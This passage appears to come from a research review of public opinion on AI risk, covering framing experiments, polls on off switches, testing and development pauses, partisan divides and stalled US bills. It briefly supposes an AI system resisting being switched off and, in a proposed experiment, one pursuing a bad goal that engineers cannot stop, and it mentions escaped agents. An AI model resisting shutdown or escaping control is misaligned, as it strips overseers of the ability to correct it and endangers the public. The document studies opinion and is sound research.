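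*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar gap between beliefs and policy support. Its 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy, read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, or read nothing. Whether the information was attributed to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100.

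The text about AI's energy use worsened people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points but increased support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5.4 points. The researchers had predicted that support would increase, so they tested only for an increase. The 5.4-point increase would narrowly miss statistical significance under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction.

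In both experiments, the negative text moved beliefs by 13 to 15% of the scale and support for regulation by about 3%. Support may have moved less because many people already want regulation. The control group in the energy experiment averaged 42 on the scale from −100 to +100. But that left plenty of room for an increase, so other things, such as distrust of government, probably also keep worry from increasing support.

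The positive text had the largest effect on policy support, increasing support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. This was almost three times as much as the negative text increased support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, which is what the subsidy would pay for, while the negative text was about AI in general.

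If support moves most when a message closely matches a policy, a story about AI scams should raise support for a law against scams more than support for a pause in AI development. The evidence for this is thin. People may also have weaker opinions about heating subsidies than about regulation, which would make their opinions about subsidies easier to change.

Beliefs are less specific. People who read about AI's energy use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. Such a text gives no reason to fear scams or runaway machines, so the change seems to reflect the general feeling about AI that the affect heuristic predicts.

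Shorter messages have smaller effects. In the 2021 research note *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, one group read a sentence about social progress and another read a sentence warning that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing robots from films, but the pictures had no effect.

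A message can also change who seems to control AI without describing a different danger. In a survey for Diffusion's *UK Compass* in November and December 2025, 2,911 British adults each answered one of three versions of a question about regulating AI. One version was neutral, one mentioned dependence on American technology and one mentioned competition with China. Diffusion reports that support for regulation rose by 10 percentage points with the American version and 2 with the Chinese one. The American version may have done better because it gave people a reason to regulate, whereas competition with China can equally be a reason to develop AI faster.

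### Which messages make people want to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or writing to their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

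Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A message scores above zero if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and below zero if they did the reverse. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high rating.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

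The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score badly even if all 18 would persuade people to act. There was no control group, and nobody had to sign or write anything. People also aren't very good at predicting what would persuade them. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

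Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or help others campaign, and their paper argues for mobilizing the public. This may have affected which messages they wrote and how confidently they recommend a strategy, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could noticeably lower the average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real" pulled the mental health average down from about zero.

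Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, has since run a randomized experiment with 3,467 adults in Britain. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group planned to compare harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure real actions as well as intentions. In the results, published in March 2026, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

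Because the strongest harm scored exactly 100, the index seems to score the harms relative to each other. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean only 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a prediction. But that overall figure doesn't show how much less often people signed after reading about extinction.

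Extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both tests, which makes the result more credible. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, so these results may be compatible. News also influenced the British answers. Participants expressed more anger about child safety during the week when people's use of the chatbot Grok to make sexual images was a major scandal.

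Diffusion's survey also tested five policy messages, which everyone heard as audio recordings in random order. Afterwards, people rated each message's persuasiveness from 0 to 100.

| Message | What it proposed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies need consent and must pay to use people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
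| Workers | A say for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Human control of AI, with safeguards built now | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach that favours innovation, with clear rules | 67.1 |

Diffusion concludes that people don't engage with the argument about long-term risk. But the message making that argument finished only five points behind the best one and beat the one about innovation. The messages also differed in much more than the danger they described. The copyright message called what AI companies do "robbery", and support rose sharply when people heard that line. A warning about runaway AI might have done better if it had been equally blunt and named a culprit.

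In one of Diffusion's focus groups, held in April 2026, a participant called the idea of losing control "scaremongering" and another said you could just "pull the plug out". Some Americans gave the second objection in 2023 as their reason for rejecting the extinction warning. A message explaining why a system might resist being switched off would at least address that objection, but none of the five messages seems to have been written to do so.

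### Why extinction may be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so warnings about rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. They engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

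The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit the first reason well. By September, most Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so they don't seem to dismiss the danger when asked about it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also made people more likely to believe in the danger. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, people considered preventing extinction a priority that deserves much more money and effort.

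Most of the rise in concern in 2026 came before the extinction warnings that September, in answers to a question about daily life, so the rise doesn't show that such warnings work. It fits the researchers' view that everyday harms are what make people worry more.

Their third reason explains the overall ranking better than it explains the details. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although most people of that age have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. They could have been thinking of relatives, but it seems just as likely that people care about harm to others when they can picture it.

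People may also rank extinction last because they think it is unlikely, or because they don't see how a petition would prevent it. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in one Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures against a planned data centre and stopped the project. The numbers aren't comparable because signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest, but the people in Pennsylvania also had a specific decision to influence and a good chance of winning.

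An experiment could test this explanation. Some people would read only about the risk of extinction, while others would also read that a vote on a particular safety law was a week away and that a few hundred letters could decide it. If the second group wrote many more letters, the problem would be more that nobody has told people what to do about the risk than that they can't face the subject.

### Do extinction warnings help or hinder?

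The argument over extinction warnings is partly about where attention should go. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and argued that the discussion should focus on present risks. The House of Lords considered apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

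Hoes and Gilardi provide the best evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract the public, but they don't test whether the warnings distract policymakers. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious without choosing between them, while a parliament has time for only so many bills. To test that, researchers would need evidence of what ministers, officials and editors do after these warnings, such as which bills ministers bring forward.

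The claim that the warnings backfire has even less support. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a popular movement built around catastrophe could be counterproductive, but a message can come last in a ranking without putting anyone off. To show that a message backfires, researchers would have to find that people who read it support regulation less, or sign fewer petitions, than people who read no message.

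FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI differently. The advice is based on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. It may not apply to warnings that extinction is possible but preventable, since they don't present harm as inevitable.

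Trippenbach and colleagues would rather begin with concerns about jobs and children, and use that pressure to get rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For instance, parents alarmed by suicides linked to chatbots might help win safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. The researchers mainly want to make AI matter more to the public, because they think people already favour regulation but rank AI low among public issues.

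Their plan depends on whether people who are angry about one harm will support rules broad enough to cover others. The researchers admit that a campaign could end with age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. The energy experiment gives some reason to expect a narrow result like this, since the positive text had its largest policy effect on a measure that closely matched it. But politicians, who write the laws, may choose a broad one even if voters asked for a narrow one.

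### How long the effects last, and what happens when people hear both sides

The experiments with headlines, articles and texts about energy measured people's answers soon after reading, so they don't show whether the effects lasted until the next day or would last until an election. In real news, people also hear the same warning many times, from sources they chose. This could make the effect larger, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

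By February 2024, extinction warnings had been in the news for about a year, so participants, including those in the control groups, had probably already seen several. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. A small effect could mean that the earlier warnings had already persuaded most of those open to persuasion.

People's ratings of a message can change within a few minutes. Diffusion had people move a dial while they listened to each message. Ten seconds in, the message about innovation scored highest (62.5) and the one about long-term risk scored lowest (53.9). When people rated the messages afterwards, the long-term risk message was ahead by about three points. A campaign that tests its adverts only by instant reactions might therefore drop a message that people find persuasive once they have thought about it.

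In April 2023, YouGov randomly divided people into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those who heard no arguments, 61% among those who heard an argument in favour, and 60% among those who heard arguments on both sides, as people usually do in politics. Opinions on the pause were apparently either quite firm or too vague for a short argument to change.

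Diffusion also tested two arguments for regulation against an argument for innovation. One was about wealth and the other, labelled "takeover", was apparently about AI taking over. Both beat the argument for innovation, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the public won't listen to arguments about losing control.

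In the energy experiment, the positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points on a 200-point scale (which could be chance), and the negative text raised it by 5.4. People who read both would end up about one point more supportive if the effects simply added up, but they may not. In the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people with different worldviews drew opposite conclusions from the same balanced text. When that happens, the average can stay the same while the public becomes more divided, so researchers should report results for different groups as well as the average.

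### An experiment on misuse, accidents and loss of control

No experiment from 2026 seems to have varied misuse, accident and loss of control directly while measuring support for policies. Carro and Lagnado came close by varying who decided to hack into bank accounts, but they asked about blame rather than policy support. Hoes and Gilardi compared catastrophe with present harms, which differ in size and timing as well as cause. The 2024 article about risks combined errors, surveillance and other problems.

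The missing experiment would keep the damage the same and change only the cause. In every version, an AI system that manages a power grid would leave a city without electricity for two days. One group would read that criminals had ordered the system to do it, and another that it had failed because of faulty data. A third would read that the system was pursuing a badly chosen goal and that engineers couldn't stop it. A control group would read about something unrelated.

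Everyone would then rate several measures, including tougher penalties for criminals who use AI, compulsory safety tests, a required off switch and a pause in developing more powerful systems. If people match the remedy to the cause, the first story should mainly increase support for penalties, the second for tests, and the third for the off switch or the pause. If all three stories increased support for every measure equally, the type of danger would matter little.

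The researchers would also need to measure the other outcomes. They could ask people to rank AI among other national issues, offer them a real petition to sign, and repeat the questions a month later. Half of each group could read a reply from an AI company before answering.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose a story changes support by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, about as much as the 2024 article did, and answers vary as widely as support for bans did in the 2023 American survey. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effects of two stories differed by only 0.1 points, they would need about 4,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

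A fifth group could read that the system cut the power because it had come to hate people. Comparing this group with the one that read that engineers couldn't stop the system would show whether malice increases support more than loss of control alone. If support for a pause rose only in the group that read about hatred, support for measures against loss of control might depend on a picture of AI as hateful, which most experts don't share.

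## Which safety measures do people want, and how firm is that support?

Most Americans support almost every AI safety measure that pollsters describe to them. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Far fewer wanted development to stop. When the poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, about 30% of people chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down.

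Support for binding rules has held up in most of pollsters' tests, but support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. Neither has led to a federal law on the safety of the most advanced AI.

### Does the public match the measure to the danger?

Governments can make misuse harder by limiting access to dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a virus, and they can punish people who use AI to commit crimes. To prevent accidents, companies can test systems before release, and liability for damage gives them a reason to test carefully. To reduce the risk of losing control, people can limit what a system may do without human approval, build in a reliable way to switch it off, or pause development until engineers know how to control it. Governments can address structural harm by retraining workers, supporting people who lose their jobs, or breaking up companies that become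 too powerful.

Recent American polls cover at least one safety measure for each kind of danger. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) is based on 2,036 interviews from August and September 2025. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports one of 2,000 adults. All three organizations take positions on AI policy, which may have affected how they worded their questions.

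| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | Loss of control | 86% | AI Policy Institute |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | Loss of control | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Guardrails against cyberattacks or hacking by AI | Misuse | 78% | Fathom |
| Proof that a system is safe before its release | Accidents, among others | 76% | Demand Progress |
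| Economic support for people who lose their jobs to AI | Structural harm | 72% | Fathom |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Accidents, among others | 71% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government tests for risks to national security | Misuse, among others | 59% | AI Policy Institute |

Measures against loss of control get the most support, although more Americans worry about human misuse than about autonomous AI. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement about an off switch without being told how it would work, what it would cost or who would control it, so it's hard to think of a reason to disagree. National security testing is a more specific proposal that would give a particular government a particular power. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people want the wrong remedies.

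Fathom's results show that such ratings are weak evidence of whether people match safety measures to particular dangers. Each of its eight most popular guardrails had the support of 77% or 78% of people, though their aims were as different as protecting children, stopping disinformation and keeping humans in charge. Each question named a goal but not how it would be achieved. Someone who dislikes cyberattacks will support a guardrail against them even if they have no idea what it would be.

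Other questions combine several dangers. When the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory standards, it described safeguards to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control. A voter could support the standards because of either danger.

To find out whether people match measures to dangers, pollsters would have to compare the policy views of people with different fears. Data from the Quinnipiac University Poll would allow this comparison, because it asked the same people which danger worried them more and how fast AI should develop. If people do match measures to dangers, the 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents should be more likely to choose a halt to development than the 52% who were more concerned about misuse.

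The published totals show that many people who do not mainly fear autonomous AI also want slower development. Since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 44% of adults must have wanted this without choosing autonomous AI as the greater concern. A slowdown may fit these people's concerns, because it would also give governments more time to prepare for misuse, or their support may reflect a general unease about AI.

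The German survey by Cremaschi and colleagues is still the best evidence that people support measures that match the dangers they fear. People who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to want stricter rules, but those rules were general. Evidence about narrower measures is missing, particularly for misuse. None of these polls seems to have included a question about tougher penalties for criminals who use AI, the most obvious remedy.

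### Support for a halt depends on the alternative

In polls, the share of Americans who favour stopping AI development until it is safe ranges from about a fifth to about two thirds. One of the higher results comes from a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, in which people rated several approaches separately (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, sponsored the survey.

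| What people could choose | Support for stopping until AI is safe |
|---|---|
| A rating of an immediate pause by itself (Bryson Gillette) | Just under two thirds |
| A temporary ban or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |
| A halt, a slowdown or two other options (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |

Pollsters used different wording, but both of the AI Policy Institute's questions were about a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Support was three times as high in the one where the only alternative was no regulation. Many voters apparently prefer standards to a ban but would choose a ban over no regulation.

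The same thing happened with data centres. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no rules for its AI, 57% of voters preferred the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the data centre came with safety requirements and protections for workers.

A campaigner for a ban and a campaigner for standards can therefore both truthfully say that most people agree with them. But the low figures are the better guide to what people would choose from a range of policies, while the high figures show how they might vote if Congress offered a ban or nothing.

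When people rate each policy separately, they can also support policies that conflict. In the Bryson Gillette survey, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause. More than a third must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

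Opposition to the most advanced AI is firmer. In the survey, 30% said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman" AI, described as AI that far exceeds the best people at almost all mental tasks. About another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Respondents had just read a description that mentioned both its possible benefits and extreme risks, so many were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

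*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) asked an even blunter question, whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", and 41% of one sample of 1,477 people said yes. This sample liked the Republican Party much more than the Democratic Party, and some participants had first read about AI in campaigns, so the result doesn't represent the public. Still, the question covered use as well as development, and a ban on use would take chatbots away from people who already rely on them.

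### Choosing between packages of rules

A law combines many decisions, such as what the rules are for and who writes them. To find out which of these matter to people, researchers use conjoint experiments. They show participants two policy packages with randomly chosen features and ask which they prefer. Because the features are random, researchers can measure the effect of each one separately.

Lundgren and Tallberg included such an experiment in their seven-country survey. Each proposal had three features:

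- Its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

For example, a participant might choose between safety rules that a government writes for one country and innovation rules that technology firms write for the whole world. Everyone compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

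The purpose of the rules mattered most. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. If each proposal's purpose was assigned independently at random, half of all pairs would match, and those pairs would add nothing to the gap. The gap in the other pairs would then be about 24 points, so people would choose safety over innovation about 62% to 38%.

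That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 86% to 9% for standards in the Quinnipiac poll. One reason is that both packages were forms of regulation, so people who wanted rules could get them either way. Innovation is also more attractive when presented as a goal than as something safety rules might slow down. And some participants answered carelessly, which pulls every result towards 50%.

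People in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety. The preference was weaker in India, and in China it could have been due to chance. Chinese participants preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. By contrast, voters in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* chose international treaties and organizations more often than any other option for managing the risks. Those voters had to say who should be in charge, whereas the conjoint experiment included this as one of three features.

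People seemed to adapt their preferences somewhat to how AI is used. They favoured international rules more strongly for warfare than for policing or work, and they preferred governments to firms in policing and warfare but not in the workplace. Their preference for safety was about the same in all three. However, each can involve misuse, accidents and loss of control, so the experiment doesn't show whether people adapt their preferences to the cause of harm.

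### What happens when safety has a cost?

Most poll questions about trade-offs include only one downside, slower development. In a Gallup poll, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. Majorities of both parties wanted to keep the rules.

These questions are weaker tests than they seem, because many people don't see slower development as a drawback. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 64% of Americans held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. For people who already want AI to slow down, a safety rule that slows it has a second benefit besides safety.

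Competition with China is a better test of how firm support is. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. About eight in ten chose careful development. But the question didn't say that caution would let China take the lead, so voters could choose it and still hope to stay ahead.

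In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans called human control of AI extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competition with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Many people must care about both, but the pollsters didn't ask what they would give up.

People also want regulation when they know about AI's possible benefits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% considered cures for diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. Respondents read about such benefits before the policy questions, and most still wanted heavy regulation.

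The benefits of AI seem to limit how many people reject it altogether. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. So at most about half of the public objects to AI on principle, as many opponents of genetically modified food said they did. Only 35.6% agreed that the benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI.

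Pollsters could test support more rigorously by naming a loss that people would feel. For example, they could ask whether people would support a safety law that delayed a new cancer treatment by two years or doubled the price of the chatbot they use. Some supporters would surely change their minds, but we can't tell how many from these polls.

### Do people change their minds over time?

Overall support for regulation was stable in 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% of Americans said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. When the center asked again in June and July, 68% said too little, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

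The center interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it could check whether individuals gave consistent answers. Their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, almost as high as for how often they used AI (0.66), so people don't seem to make up a new opinion each time. The center didn't report the correlation for the regulation question.

Support also extends to many people who are optimistic about AI. Among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43% said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative one. If good news about AI led pessimists to adopt the views of today's optimists, support would fall but not disappear.

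### How much do voters care?

People can hold a stable opinion for years without ever basing a vote on it. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The survey predates the escaped agents and the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now. In the June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities. A ranking can also understate AI's importance, because someone who puts unemployment first may be worried about it because of AI.

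Data centres seem to be one AI issue that people now care about more. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, far more than chance would explain. Demand for more regulation barely changed over the same months. Unlike safety tests at AI companies, data centres are visible from the road and may make people worry about their electricity bills.

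*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Institute for Family Studies, found that Americans were willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI. The institute has campaigned against overriding state AI laws, although it says it tried to word its questions neutrally. The bigger problem is that a survey about AI focuses people's attention on AI, while in an election they may agree with one candidate about AI and with the other about taxes, abortion and immigration.

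### Could the parties divide opinion?

Democrats and Republicans still agree on many safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The institute calls the partisan differences negligible. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a wider gap on formal review of the most advanced models before release, which 76% of Democrats but 64% of Republicans told the institute they would support.

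When an issue is new, a party may not yet have a position for people to adopt. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American legislators, found early support for AI policy in both parties and attributes it partly to this lack of party cues. If that explanation is right, the agreement may not last once party leaders take sides.

President Trump has now argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Opinion on the speed of AI may already reflect this. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22, which is probably too much to be chance alone. But the two pollsters use different panels and methods, so we can't be sure that Republicans changed their minds.

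Even in September, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control. Trump's argument was about speed and may have divided opinion only on that. A party could still turn an off switch or a safety test into a partisan issue by presenting it as the other side's attempt to hold America back.

Republican voters also have no single party line on AI to follow as long as prominent Republicans disagree with each other. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen.

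Views of AI companies may become partisan before views of AI rules do. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a May reputation poll, Republicans rated Nvidia, Meta and X higher than Democrats did, and the gap was growing, while the gap for Anthropic was 1 point. If Republicans come to see AI companies as allies, they may become less willing to regulate them.

### What has this support produced in law?

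By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer from that month.

The proposals differ on measures that most people support. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, although 86% of Americans seem to want them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This liability would address accidents and some cases of loss of control. The act would also let the government require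 limits on how fast AI's abilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is consistent with public opinion. Only 16% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. The Senate took a similar position when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision against state AI rules from a larger bill, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. But that vote blocked a change, which is much easier for Congress than passing one.

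In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. In the AI Policy Institute's survey that month, voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

### Why is there no law yet?

**Voters don't punish politicians for inaction.** Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions decide the outcome, which gives technology lobbyists more influence. Wealthy donors have also set up political funds to help elect candidates who oppose AI regulation. A senator who disappoints these donors may face expensive adverts, but may face no consequences for ignoring the 86%. This explanation fits the evidence well up to 2025, but less well if AI has since become a major election issue, although data centres may account for much of that change.

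**Fear of China influences Congress more than it influences voters.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against AI regulation. It quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Democrats have used similar language. Members of Congress may believe voters would blame them if China won, even if those voters now ask for caution.

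**Politicians resemble the people who care less about safety.** In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. Most members of Congress fit that description. But such respondents still preferred safety, and they favoured government authority more strongly than others did. Their weaker preference for safety might therefore explain weaker rules, but not the absence of any rules.

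**People agree on the goal but not on who should pursue it.** In early 2026, 63% of voters told Fox News they lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Fathom found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. The figure for technology companies is hard to reconcile with the widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders in the Quinnipiac poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

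This disagreement is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. In the conjoint experiment, people cared far less about who wrote the rules than about what the rules were for. Li and colleagues also found that people named governments and AI companies about equally often when asked who should deal with AI's harms. Many might therefore accept a law that gave both a role.

**Congress can't tell from broad support which bill to pass.** People who support standards, testing, an off switch and human control could be satisfied with any of the three proposals, or with something much weaker. A politician can vote for a modest bill and truthfully claim to have acted on AI safety. Congress is also slow on most subjects, and either chamber can reject a bill, or the president can veto it, even when most voters want it.

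These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. About seven in ten voters in each party support protecting employees who report dangers at AI companies, and such protection would hardly help China. If fear of China is the main obstacle, Congress should find this measure much easier to pass than mandatory testing. If the main obstacle is that voters don't care enough, the measure should stall too.
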